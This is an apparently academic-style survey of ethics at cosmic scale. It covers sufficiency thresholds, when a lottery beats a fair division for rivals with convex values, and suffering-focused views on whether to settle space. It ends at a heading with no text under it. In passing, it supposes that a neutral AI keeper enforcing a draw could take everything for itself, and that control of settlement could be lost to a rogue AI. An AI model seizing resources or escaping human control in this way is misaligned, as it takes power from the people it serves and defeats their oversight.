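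In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji describes a view on which priority for the worse off shrinks continuously to zero at the threshold. Squared shortfalls behave this way below the threshold. With a threshold of 10, an extra unit reduces the sum of squared shortfalls by 15 if it goes to someone at 2 and by 1 if it goes to someone at 9. On Benbaji's view, unlike with squared shortfalls, benefits above the threshold still add value.

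Medical emergencies seem to support headcounts, but a shortfall measure gives the same answer if it measures welfare instead of medicine. Suppose six patients each need three pills to survive and there are twelve pills. Doctors should save four patients rather than give everyone two pills and save nobody. If shortfalls are measured in pills and squared, the equal division looks better, with a total of 6 instead of 18. But two pills leave a patient as badly off as none, so a welfare shortfall also favours saving four.

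The two approaches can coincide if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Chambers and Ye suggest treating it as random and calculating the expected number of people who reach it. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, Ada has a 20% chance of having enough, Ben has a 90% chance and Cleo is certain to. The expected headcount is 2.1, which is 3 minus a tenth of the total shortfall below 10, so raising the expected headcount is the same as reducing the total shortfall. If low thresholds are more likely than high ones, with the likelihood falling steadily to zero at 10, raising the expected headcount is the same as reducing the sum of squared shortfalls.

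### Inequality among people who have enough

Crisp imagined a choice in Beverly Hills between giving fine wine to 10 rich people at level 80 or to 10,000 even richer people at level 90, where each person would gain two units. He saw no reason to favour the first group merely because they were worse off. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, suspects that readers agree because they think of money and assume that both groups are equally well off. He would also rather neither group got the wine while children die of preventable causes. Crisp (2003) replied in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* that his numbers stood for wellbeing in an abstract case and weren't meant to describe our world.

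Temkin has a better case, in which his daughters, Andrea and Becky, both have excellent lives but Andrea is slightly luckier in everything. She even finds a $20 note on every weekly walk, while Becky never finds one. If Temkin saw a note first, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. He would do this because he thinks it unfair for one sister to be worse off through no fault of her own. He wouldn't feel compassion for Becky, whose life lacks nothing important.

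Crisp suspects that this concern for relative fairness comes from envy, which people have generalised through sympathy. Temkin answers that people sympathise only with complaints that seem reasonable to them, and he stipulates that Becky isn't envious.

Casal objects that sufficiency permits too much. Everyone could have enough while family background or racial discrimination determined who had far more. The earliest generations could take everything beyond what later people need to reach the threshold. The first space settlers could claim nearly every reachable galaxy, provided they left enough for everyone else.

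Knight replies that this refutes Frankfurt's original doctrine, on which providing enough is the only goal of distribution, but not a theory on which providing enough merely comes first. On such a theory, equality can guide how people share what remains. *Why not More Equality?* also replies on Shields's behalf that he can be agnostic about inequality above the threshold instead of indifferent to it, and that there may be pragmatic reasons to deal with deprivation first. That reply works only while some people lack enough, because the inhabitants of common-sense utopia would have to decide whether the remaining inequalities mattered.

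Temkin's objection damages sufficiency as a complete theory of justice, but a satiable view can accept it without implying that more resources are always better. People who already have enough can share more equally at any level of wealth. If further gains to these people also have value in themselves, however, additional resources may keep improving the world.

### What enough would cost

Meeting an absolute threshold for a fixed population takes few resources by cosmic standards. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶. Ten billion people who each used 10,000 times as much energy as the average person does today would need less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

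The last few cases may take far more resources than the rest. Widerquist argues in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* that rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will keep pushing people below the threshold. If helping them takes absolute priority, society must devote everything it can spare to ever harder cases, and nobody may consume more than the sufficient amount. Casal acknowledges that some patients can't reach the threshold and asks for adequate protection instead. The problem matters less for a view that measures shortfall but doesn't give absolute priority to removing it. If one star's resources remove 99% of the shortfall, such a view is already past its satiation point, even if the resources of all the other stars couldn't remove the rest.

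Population growth is a bigger problem, because the resources needed equal the threshold per person multiplied by the number of people. At 1% growth a year, a population doubles about every 70 years. If the population needs one star at the start, it needs about 10²² stars after 73 doublings, which take about 5,100 years. At 0.1% growth a year, the same number of doublings takes about 51,000 years.

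This calculation leaves out the speed-of-light limit on travel, which would make resources run short much sooner. After about 2,500 years of 1% growth, the population would need 10¹¹ stars, as many as there are in the Milky Way. By then, no ship could have gone further than that many light years, about a fortieth of the galaxy's width.

Sufficiency is satiable only when combined with a view about who will exist. Different measures of sufficiency have very different implications when the population can change.

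| What counts | Adding a person who has enough | Returns to resources |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people with enough | Always an improvement | Linear |
| Share of people with enough | An improvement only while someone lacks enough | Flat once one person has enough |
| Total shortfall | No difference | None, because an empty world has no shortfall |
| Number with enough, up to a target | An improvement until the target | Threshold-shaped |

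Casal cites Edward Page as favouring maximising the number of people above the threshold. On that view, the best civilisation would settle every reachable star system with as many people as possible who had just enough. If the aim is instead to minimise shortfalls, no future could be better than extinction, because nobody would be left below the threshold. Casal rejects extinction as a way to prevent deprivation and proposes a duty to leave "enough for enough others", where "enough others" means a population large enough to carry on what makes humanity valuable. She notes that John Stuart Mill thought Britain's population ample in 1848, when it was almost 28 million.

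### Where to draw the line

Applying sufficientarianism requires a threshold, but the literature contains almost nothing on how to select one, according to *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026). One proposal is to leave the choice to fair democratic procedures.

The lowest candidate for the threshold is subsistence. Crisp thinks compassion extends further, because a poor minority in a rich society might have all its needs met and still have a claim to some of the others' wealth. A threshold can also consist of *capabilities*, the things a person is able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum's list of ten includes bodily health, practical reason and a life of normal length. Axelsen and Nielsen also defend a capability threshold, which Knight describes as freedom from duress. For Frankfurt, people have enough money if they are content, or could reasonably be content, with no more than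 they have.

Crisp considered whether the threshold should rise if the universe held trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth. His intuition was that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being. Meeting any of these thresholds for a fixed population would probably take far less than the resources of one star, so the choice between them makes little difference at cosmic scales.

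Some thresholds cannot be reached with any amount of resources. A contented dog may never reach the welfare level that counts as enough for a human. Crisp recognised that if a single threshold applied to all species, giving the dog better biscuits could take priority over relieving the pain of 1,000 people already above it. He was willing to take that conclusion seriously, but also considered judging each being by a standard appropriate to it.

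If having enough requires equal standing with neighbours, the threshold rises as they get richer. According to Knight, Robert Huseby argues that it is harder to be content if many others are much better off, and Axelsen and Nielsen argue that relative deprivation can reduce a person's freedom. Suppose that having enough requires a + b × m, where a is a fixed amount, m is the average that other people own and b is the weight given to their wealth. If b is 0.5 and everyone owns the same amount, each person needs 2a to have enough. If the neighbours then become a billion times richer, the requirement rises about half a billion-fold, and someone who still owns 2a no longer has enough.

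Such a threshold keeps rising as other people's wealth grows. If b is above 1, two groups' thresholds can't both be met. If each group needed 10% more than the other, and they took turns catching up, the target would rise from one star to 10²² stars in about 530 steps. An upper limit on wealth would stop the rise, since the requirement could never exceed a + b times the limit. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* explores this combination of a minimum and a maximum for other reasons. Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* instead combines a fixed threshold with one that moves with relative fairness. More resources can help people reach the fixed threshold, but reaching the moving one also depends on how people share them.

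### Languages and species

Some thresholds apply to groups. A language dies out within a few generations if too few people speak it and teach it to their children, even if those speakers are rich and healthy. Once enough people do, another million speakers add little for someone who only wants the language to survive.

Counting how many pass the threshold makes more sense for languages than for individuals. Suppose that ten languages each need 10,000 more speakers and that schools can train 50,000. Dividing the places equally would lose all ten languages, while concentrating them would save five. The five lost languages wouldn't suffer, although their speakers might. There are also enough people to save every language. If each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages needed 100,000 speakers, the total would be 700 million, less than a tenth of the world's population.

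For species, the threshold is smoother because survival is a matter of probability. Suppose a refuge has a 10% chance of failing over some long period, and refuges fail independently. One refuge then gives a species a 90% chance of survival, and three give it a 99.9% chance. Someone who cares only about the species surviving that period has reached their satiation point with the first refuge.

People who care about each animal can't accept that sparing a certain number is enough. Gro Harlem Brundtland, whose commission popularised the idea of sustainable development, supported Norwegian whaling on the grounds that enough whales were spared. Casal objects that this ignores the interests of the whales and of future people who would have enjoyed encountering them.

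She distinguishes minimal conservationists, who would restrict environmental damage only until enough nature is safe, from maximal conservationists, who think people who have enough should preserve as much nature as possible. Her arguments concern animals, ecosystems and future people, so they may not apply to lifeless planets. But for a maximal conservationist who also valued lifeless planets, the value of settling stars would rise until everyone had enough and then fall with every further star.

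## Convex returns and when a lottery beats a fair division

Someone whose values have a threshold is easy to satisfy only if the threshold is low. If two rivals each need 60% of all resources to achieve anything they want, an equal division means neither achieves anything, while tossing a coin for the whole gives each an even chance of success. A coin toss also beats an equal division, on average, whenever both rivals have convex returns, meaning that each further unit of resources adds more value than the one before.

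Suppose two rivals each value a share x of all resources at x². An even split is then worth 0.25 to each. A coin toss for everything gives each rival an equal chance of 1 or 0, which averages 0.5, so both do twice as well by tossing as by splitting evenly. No other division could match the toss for both, because a guaranteed share is worth 0.5 only if it is about 71% of the total, and they cannot both have that much.

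| Value of a share x | Even split | Coin toss for everything |
|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| x (linear) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x² (convex) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 below 60% of the total, 1 from there on | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 below 40% of the total, 1 from there on | 1 | 0.5 |

People with linear values are indifferent, because only their average share matters and both arrangements give them half on average. People with concave values prefer the split. On the square-root curve, half is worth 0.71, so they would gain 0.29 by winning the toss and lose 0.71 by losing it.

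Rivals with unequal holdings can use a weighted lottery. If one controls 90% of the resources and the other 10%, their shares are worth 0.81 and 0.01 on the x² curve. A lottery for everything that gives them 90% and 10% chances of winning has expected values of 0.9 and 0.1, so each gains 0.09 in expectation.

### The concave envelope

The *concave envelope* of someone's value function v is the lowest concave curve that never passes below v, counting straight lines as concave. Its height at x is the highest average value they can get from a gamble whose average share is x. For v(x) = x², the envelope is the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

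To prove this, take a gamble that gives shares x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and let x be the average share. Let c be any concave curve that never passes below v. Then

p₁v(x₁) + p₂v(x₂) + … ≤ p₁c(x₁) + p₂c(x₂) + … ≤ c(x).

The first step holds because v never exceeds c. The second holds because, on a concave curve, a gamble is never worth more than getting its average share for certain. So a gamble's expected value under v can't exceed the value, at its average share, of any concave curve that v never exceeds.

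Let B(x) be the highest average value that gambles with an average share of x can reach. B is never below v, because receiving x for certain counts as a gamble. B is also concave, because a gamble between two gambles is itself a gamble. B is therefore one of the curves that no gamble can rise above, and it must be the lowest of them.

A gamble beats a guaranteed share of the same expected size wherever the concave envelope of v lies above v. For v(x) = x², this is true of every share between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints. If v is concave, it is its own envelope, so gambling never helps.

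Two rivals can't always both reach their envelopes. With a threshold of 60%, the envelope at half of the total is 0.83, which a rival would reach with an 83% chance of getting 60% of the resources. But only one rival can have 60%, so a fair lottery gives each at most a 50% chance. If three rivals each need half of the resources, two of them can have enough, so a fair lottery can give each a two-thirds chance, which equals the envelope at a third of the total.

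### One draw for everything

The lottery's gain over an even split shrinks toward zero as the rivals divide the resources into more lots and toss a separate coin for each. With n equal lots, a rival's average value on the x² curve is 0.25 + 0.25/n.

| Number of separate tosses | Average value on x² | Chance of getting at least 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.275 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 3% |
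| 1,000 | 0.25025 | Less than one in a billion |

As the number of tosses grows, each rival's share tends toward half. Tossing separately for each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would give almost exactly the same result as dividing them equally.

This also limits what people with convex values can gain by trading risk. Forethought notes that groups with different attitudes to risk could trade, since even a very advanced society may be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A group that likes risk could take the doubtful galaxies and leave the certain ones to others. But if whether each galaxy is settled is independent of the others, owning a billion doubtful galaxies is almost as safe as owning a smaller number for certain. The trade gives the group the gamble it wants only if a single unknown fact determines whether all of them are already settled.

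### How reckless convex views are

Moorhouse and MacAskill set convex views aside as "ultra-fanatical", because such views can favour accepting a high risk of extinction just to settle space slightly faster.

Whether that is true depends on how convex the view is. Suppose that expanding faster would bring in 1% more resources. On a linear view, the gain is worth an extinction risk of up to 1%. If value grows with the square of resources, the gain is worth a risk of up to 2%. If value grows with the hundredth power, it is worth a risk of up to 63%. The objection is strong against steep curves, and against thresholds that only the extra 1% would let us cross. Against a mildly convex view, it is only about twice as strong as against a linear one.

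The difference between the linear and quadratic views is much larger when the safe option is small. If value is linear in resources, any chance of the whole reachable universe better than one in 20 billion beats a guaranteed Milky Way. If value grows with the square of resources, any chance better than one in 4 × 10²⁰ is enough. But anyone who finds the second gamble absurd will probably find the first absurd too.

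Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that convex views aren't separable, meaning that the value of adding something depends on what else exists. If value is the square of the total good in the universe, a second block of stars adds three times as much value as the first. This dependence can make the view nearly linear in practice. If other civilisations have already put 10³⁰ stars to good use, the value we add with our 10²² is proportional to the number of stars we use, to within about five parts in a billion.

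With convex returns, the possibility that other civilisations exist dominates the calculation, because each star we settle is worth much more if the total is already large. Under a low ceiling on the value of the universe, the possibility that we are alone dominated instead. Even if the odds of other civilisations existing are one in a million, that case accounts for over 99% of the value we could expect to add. Someone with this view should therefore act almost as if their values were linear, and would gain very little from a coin toss. Convexity makes a practical difference mainly to people who care about what they or their own group achieve.

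### Who might have convex values

Some projects, such as a bridge, are worthless until they are finished. But a project that needs one galaxy would cause little conflict between two rivals who have ten billion galaxies each, since each could complete it ten billion times. An even division between them makes a project impossible only if the project needs more than half of all resources.

Other aims count only if they succeed everywhere. Someone might want a single language or law for all people, or an end to all cruelty, and some religious missions are also universal. One test is to offer a choice between certain success in 99% of the universe and a 1% chance of success everywhere, with no success otherwise. Anyone for whom only complete success counts would take the 1% chance. Most people who say they want cruelty to end everywhere would surely take the 99%, which puts their values much closer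 to linear. Strictly universal aims are also easy to block, because a single group that stays out of the draw can keep the winner from succeeding everywhere.

For people who want to dominate, the threshold is just above half, or wherever one side becomes strong enough to control the other. A lottery may not appeal to them, though. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, an article about John Broome's theory of fairness, mentions two competing states that would rather see a prestigious project go to neither than each have an even chance of getting it. If winning is worth 1, sharing 0 and losing −2, a coin toss is worth −0.5 on average, so sharing is better. This problem doesn't show up with the x² curve because the curve sets the value of losing at 0, the same as extinction, whatever the winner does with the universe.

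Economies of scale can also produce convex returns. Ten people can form 45 friendships and 20 people can form 190, so for someone who valued every possible friendship, value would grow roughly with the square of the population. This growth can't continue across the cosmos, because a message between neighbouring galaxies takes millions of years. Once a civilisation consists of many regions too far apart to interact, doubling the number of regions only doubles the number of friendships.

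There is little evidence that many people have convex moral values. In the population experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants' preference for the larger of two happy civilisations weakened as the numbers grew. If their values were convex, it should have strengthened, and faster than if their values were linear.

The best-known case for a convex curve concerns money. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage asked why the same person will often buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Someone who finds each extra dollar less useful than the last should refuse every fair bet. Since people do gamble, Alfred Marshall had concluded that maximising usefulness couldn't explain how they choose under risk. Friedman and Savage proposed a curve that is concave at low incomes, convex in the middle and concave again at high incomes. The convex stretch covers gains large enough to lift someone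 into a higher social class. A person near its lower end will insure their house because the loss would fall on the concave part below. They will also buy a lottery ticket because the prize could carry them across the convex part.

The same curve implies that someone in the middle of the convex stretch would gladly accept a coin toss between poverty and riches, which few people would do. People may buy lottery tickets for fun, or because they misjudge the odds.

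### Whether the average is the right measure

Rivals with convex values have a simple case for holding a draw, since it gives each of them a fair chance of winning and a higher average value than a split. The case assumes that average value is the right measure, that a fair chance is fair treatment, that the loser will honour the result and that nobody can rig it.

The lottery is drawn only once, so it cannot be defended by the common argument that maximizing expected value comes out ahead over many gambles. Repeating the draw with smaller stakes would remove the reason for holding it.

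A better defence relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but under these x² only summarises which gambles a person prefers. Someone may think that an empire twice as large is four times as glorious and still refuse to bet half of it on a coin toss at even odds. If so, x² measures how glorious they find an empire, and their value function is some other curve.

Others reject the conditions. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew imagines a commodity of which every extra unit is equally useful. He expects most people to agree that one may prefer 30 units for certain to an even chance of 100 units or nothing, although the gamble averages 50. Lara Buchak's theory of weighted probabilities allows this preference. If someone treats a probability p of the better outcome as p², the gamble counts as 25 units. If that person also values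 a share x of the resources at x², a coin toss for everything and an even split are both worth 0.25.

The rivals may also be large groups. A leader with a grand project could gain from a lottery that most members would refuse, because the members have concave returns to resources and half of the universe would satisfy them completely.

### Fair chances and fair shares

Many people think a lottery is the fair way to allocate something when two people have an equal claim to it and only one can have it. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used this idea against the economist John Harsanyi, who had derived a form of utilitarianism partly from the assumption that social choices meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and it would be equally good to give it to either. The conditions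 then imply that tossing a coin is as good as giving the kidney to one of them without a toss. Diamond thought the toss was better because it was fair.

Harsanyi (1974), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, replied that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality" and that giving moral weight to artificial randomness would lead to policies few people could accept.

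Diamond compared a coin toss with giving everything to one person, but rivals for the universe can also divide it. This option matters on Broome's theory, as Piller explains it, because Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two claims are equal, an even split is perfectly fair, and so is giving both people nothing. A lottery is second best because it gives people equal chances but unequal outcomes.

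Some legal theorists disagree, arguing that a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal chances, so that everyone gets the same. Piller answers that when people divide a cake, nothing is left over, but when they divide the chances of getting a kidney, one of them still gets a whole kidney.

Broome accepts that the benefits of a lottery can outweigh the loss of fairness, but he offers no formula for deciding when they do. For rivals with a 60% threshold, an even split is no better than giving them both nothing, so the benefits of the lottery seem decisive. For rivals on the x² curve, the split has some value, so the choice is closer. A loser who agreed to the lottery has less to complain about, but people born later will live with the result without having agreed to it.

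Broome's theory also suggests a weighted lottery when claims are unequal, giving the stronger claim a better chance. Brad Hooker objects that if a medicine could save either one person's life or another person's little finger, it would be wrong to give the finger a one-in-a-thousand chance, even if the life matters a thousand times more. Piller replies that when claims are so unequal, Broome's theory counts satisfying the stronger one as fairer than holding a weighted lottery. A faction that owns a millionth of all resources might therefore have no claim in fairness to a one-in-a-million chance of ruling everything, even if its rivals would be willing to offer it.

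### Honouring the result

Convex values give people a reason to fight. Suppose a war destroys a share d of all resources and gives each of two rivals an even chance of winning the rest. On the x² curve, the war has an expected value of 0.5 × (1 − d)². Leaving aside the deaths, this is better than an even split unless the war destroys more than about 29% of all resources. On a linear view, the war is worse than an even split if it destroys anything. A peaceful lottery offers the same odds without the destruction, which may be the best argument for it.

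The risk of conflict returns once the loser is known, because a loser who accepts the result gets nothing, while one who rebels with a 10% chance of success can expect a value of up to 0.1. Sharing some of the prize is an inefficient way to prevent this. If value is the square of one's share of resources, leaving the loser 10% lowers the winner's value from 1 to 0.81 and raises the loser's only to 0.01.

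Satisfying the ordinary wants of the people on the losing side would take far fewer resources. One star's resources are enough for a common-sense utopia, and giving them up would lower the winner's value by only about 2 × 10⁻²². The losing leaders' cause would still have failed, but their people would have a lot to lose in a rebellion.

The rivals could also hand control of the resources to a neutral keeper before the draw. Forethought expects superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible between groups that don't trust each other. But a keeper strong enough to enforce the result against either side could take everything for itself. Enforcing any promises the winner made to the loser may be harder than enforcing the draw, since the winner's power grows with every star it settles.

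### Preventing a rigged draw

On the x² curve, raising a side's odds of winning from 50% to 51% is worth a hundredth of the best possible future, so both sides would have an enormous incentive to cheat. Cryptographers have a method for tossing a coin between people who don't trust each other. Each side secretly picks 0 or 1 and seals its choice so that it can't be changed. Then both reveal their numbers, and the first side wins if they match. As long as one side chooses at random and keeps its choice secret until then, the odds are even whatever the other side does.

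The side that opens second could see that it has lost and refuse to open its number, so a refusal has to count as a loss. The seal is the weak point, because a side that could read the other's number before choosing its own would win every time.

Groups might also manipulate who takes part. If three groups have equal chances and one splits in two, its members' combined chance rises from a third to a half. Giving each group a chance proportional to its resources removes that incentive.

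### Getting the gain without a gamble

When convex returns come from economies of scale, the rivals can often pool their resources. Suppose a share x of all resources produces x² units of something both sides want, such as astronomical data. If each side works separately with half the resources, each produces 0.25 units. If they pool everything, they produce one unit and can each take 0.5 for certain. If the data can be copied, both get the full unit.

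Pooling also works for some rivals with different aims. In Forethought's example, a group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom might together create a society whose members have both. Pooling doesn't work for people who each want to own the universe, or for worshippers of two deities if nobody can worship both at once.

The two sides could take turns. If each controls everything for half of the time, and each moment of full control is worth the same, both get 0.5 without any risk of getting nothing. This fails if the aim must last forever, or if the first side uses up what the second needs. Stars burn their fuel only once, so if a project's value depends on the total energy spent on it, half of the time may mean only half of the resources. Each side would then get 0.25, as it would from an equal split.

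The side that goes first must also be willing to hand over control. Shorter turns make cheating less rewarding, but they may be too short to finish anything. A coin toss could still decide who goes first, and the loser would still get the universe, but later.

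## Suffering-focused values, for which expansion adds nothing or does harm

Lotteries and turn-taking make sense between rivals who both want to use the stars, but some people would rather nobody used them, because a larger civilisation would probably contain more suffering. *The case for suffering-focused ethics* (Gloor, 2016) uses the term "suffering-focused ethics" for all moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most of these views also give weight to other things.

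The curves for these views plot value against the number of stars people actually settle. Suppose each settled star produces, on average, h units of happiness and s units of suffering.

### From absolute to weak versions

*Negative utilitarianism* is the view that an act is right if and only if it leads to the least suffering. Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* distinguishes four forms by how much weight they give happiness.

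Absolute, or strict, negative utilitarianism gives happiness no weight. If each settled star adds suffering s, settling R stars is worth −sR, which falls with every star, or stays at zero if nobody suffers. No future can be better than extinction, so a scale that puts extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 doesn't work for this view. Ord imagines a utopia that is about to lose nearly all its joy without anyone suffering, leaving only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this.

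The indifference is less strange under the theory of wellbeing in Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017), which draws on Buddhist and Epicurean ideas. According to *tranquilism*, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if they have no craving for change. Deep meditation can then be as good as the most intense pleasure, and someone absorbed in a meal of potatoes lacks nothing by not eating pizza. Gloor imagines lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning, when a minute's walk through the cold would bring you two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life, which you would then forget. He thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay in bed. Many people may agree, but they could do so without accepting tranquilism, because it can be fine to turn down a real benefit.

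People who never exist have no cravings, so for a tranquilist, creating happy people adds nothing and creating people with cravings does harm. But Gloor doesn't offer tranquilism as a complete moral theory. He allows that people's goals can override the judgement that an empty world would be better. For example, the inhabitants of Ord's utopia could object to losing their joy because they wanted to keep it.

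In the lexical form of negative utilitarianism, happiness counts, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering. Settling each new star adds value if nobody ever suffers, but otherwise settlement is worse than leaving the stars empty. Ord's counterexample is someone in a utopia who pricks their thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose. On this view, preventing the prick would justify reducing everyone to lives with no pleasures beyond muzak and potatoes, even though the person thinks the smell was worth the prick.

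A lexical threshold avoids this by giving absolute priority only to suffering above a certain severity. In *Am I NLU or NU?*, Tomasik (2013) writes that on reflection he would not accept a day in hell for any number of days in heaven, though he was also drawn to giving extreme suffering a heavy but finite weight. With a threshold, settlement can be good while people suffer only mildly, but a single case of torture makes it worse than no settlement. If each star had a one-in-a-billion chance of one such case, 10²² stars would produce about ten trillion cases.

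Ord objects that a long series of pains, each barely milder than the last, connects agony to a pinprick. If each is only finitely many times worse than the next, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness should outweigh it. Anyone who denies this has to accept a sharp break somewhere in the series or a limit on how much value happiness can add.

The limit may be the easier of the two to accept. The online essay *Against Negative Utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher Simon Knutsson's reply that Ord may have overlooked versions in which each additional unit of happiness adds less value. Suppose that the happiness on R stars is worth R/(R+1) and that suffering subtracts 0.01 per star. The total rises to 0.81 at nine stars, falls to zero at 99 and is negative after that. No amount of happiness could make up for the suffering on 100 such stars, even though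 no pain in the series is infinitely worse than the next. This view adds up goods and bads separately, as described earlier, with no lower limit on the total for the bads.

In the weak form, suffering has a finite extra weight w. If each star adds h units of happiness and s of suffering, settling R stars is worth (h − ws)R, which rises with R if h is greater than ws and falls if it is smaller. Ord asks what scale makes a unit of suffering comparable to a unit of happiness. If the scale is how much each contributes to a person's own wellbeing, then everyone might gladly accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. With a w above 2, this trade would make the world worse, though it benefits everybody in it. The objection doesn't apply to someone who builds the weight into the scale, by holding that a day of torture is a million times as bad for the victim as a pleasant day is good, but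 that person is a classical utilitarian with an unusual view about how bad torture is.

The philosopher David Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Not creating a person therefore avoids their pain and deprives nobody of pleasure. He concludes from this asymmetry that creating a life with any pain in it does harm, however happy the life is. The pleasures of people who already exist still matter, because losing them would be a deprivation.

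| View | Settling more stars if nobody suffers | Settling more stars if some people suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute negative utilitarianism | Adds nothing | Does harm |
| Tranquilism | Adds nothing | Does harm |
| Benatar's asymmetry | Adds nothing | Does harm |
| Lexical | Adds value | Does harm |
| Lexical threshold | Adds value | Adds value until someone's suffering crosses the threshold |
| Diminishing value of happiness | Adds less and less value | Adds value at first, then does harm |
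| Weak | Adds value | Adds value or does harm, depending on w |

### How much suffering cancels the gains

Suppose that a fraction f of the resources of each settled star produces suffering and that the rest produces happiness at the same rate. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, a star is worth

(1 − f) − w × f = 1 − f(1 + w).

Expansion is worth having only if f is below 1/(1 + w).

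| Weight of suffering, w | Expansion is worth having if f is below | Value of a star if f is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.99% | −4.05 |
| 1 million | About one in a million | About −50,000 |

In draft work that allows for uncertainty about which moral view is right, MacAskill puts the weight at around 4 to 10, so his limit for f would be between 9% and 20%.

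Returns are linear on either side of the limit, so a small change in f can turn someone who wants every star settled into someone who wants none settled. If w is 10, each star adds 0.01 when f is 9% and subtracts 0.1 when f is 10%.

If f is uncertain, whether to support expansion depends on its average. Suppose f has a 90% chance of being 1% and a 10% chance of being 50%, for an average of 5.9%. Someone whose w is 20 should oppose expansion because this average exceeds their limit of 4.8%, even though they think expansion would probably turn out well.

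The formula assumes that suffering and happiness take equal resources to produce. If the resources for one unit of happiness could instead produce five units of suffering, w would have to be five times as large.

### Why settlement might spread suffering

The case against expansion combines a claim about how much suffering matters with a prediction about how much of it there would be if we expanded. Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) argues for the first claim by appealing to urgency. If we walked past a house where someone was being tortured, and could help at no risk to ourselves, we would find it hard to consider anything else more important. This example supports giving extreme suffering great weight, but it doesn't show that happiness has none, because it only compares rescue with whatever else a passer-by might do that day.

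In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) gives a probability of about 70% that space settlement by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevents. Settlers might bring wild animals to other planets, and most wild animals die painfully soon after birth. Scientists might run vast numbers of simulations that contain sentient creatures. Some useful computer programs might suffer. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that used much more of it could run far more minds. Unless very few of them suffered, total suffering would rise.

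One reply is that people who survive and learn more can stop expanding if they discover that expansion is bad. Tomasik doubts they would, because he thinks most people who gained enormous computing power would use it to run more minds.

Tomasik's 70% is a personal judgement about only the total amount of suffering. A civilisation a trillion times the size of today's would contain more suffering than today's even if the share of suffering had fallen a millionfold. Someone with a weight of 10 might think that future wonderful. The estimate counts decisively against expansion only for people who give happiness little or no weight.

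### Wanting the stars in order to keep them empty

Someone who thinks settlement does harm may still want to control as many stars as possible. Suppose rivals will settle every star they can, and each settled star adds one unit of suffering. A strict negative utilitarian who controls x of the N stars and keeps them empty reduces total suffering from N to N − x. Each further star prevents another unit, so returns to control are linear up to the last star, as they are for a total utilitarian.

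If the rivals stayed at home, controlling the stars would achieve nothing, and the same person would be content without any. Whether their values are easy to satisfy therefore depends on what everyone else would do. Restraint by most people isn't enough, because one group that keeps expanding could eventually settle whatever the others left empty.

Guarding the stars might also cause some suffering, for example in the machines that do it. If guarding a star causes g units of suffering, and the star would otherwise be settled with probability p, guarding it is worthwhile only if p is greater than g.

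Tomasik works through a similar choice between human settlement and later settlement by aliens. If settlement guided by humane values would cause half as much suffering as settlement by aliens, humans going first reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. But humane people might lose control of the settlement, for instance to a rogue AI. If there is an even chance of this, and the result would be as bad as alien settlement, human settlement causes on average 75% as much suffering as alien settlement. The chance of aliens would then have to be above 75%, and Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident.

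Control could also reduce suffering that already exists. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for probes that would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but points out that nobody has found any such animals, that most alien life might be more like bacteria or plants, and that few people might want to pay for the missions.

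### A cosmic nature preserve

Some environmentalists would oppose a rescue mission even if there were animals to rescue, because they want alien habitats left alone. They might agree with suffering-focused people about everywhere else. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as an eternal nature preserve. From other perspectives, this would waste most of the future's potential value.

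Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists who want to keep ecosystems as they are, suffering included, and animal welfarists who would remove most wild habitats to end that suffering. The two groups would disagree about what to do with any planet that has sentient life.

A strict negative utilitarian and someone who values wilderness may also disagree about controlling a galaxy. The utilitarian would consider a galaxy full of painless guard machines as good as an untouched one, but the other might think the machines had spoiled it and would much rather nobody came.

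An environmentalist's returns depend on what they want to preserve. If they value every untouched star equally, settling 1% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies destroys 1% of what they care about. If they want to preserve only a good sample of each kind of galaxy, settlers could take nearly all the rest without much loss.

### The world-destruction argument

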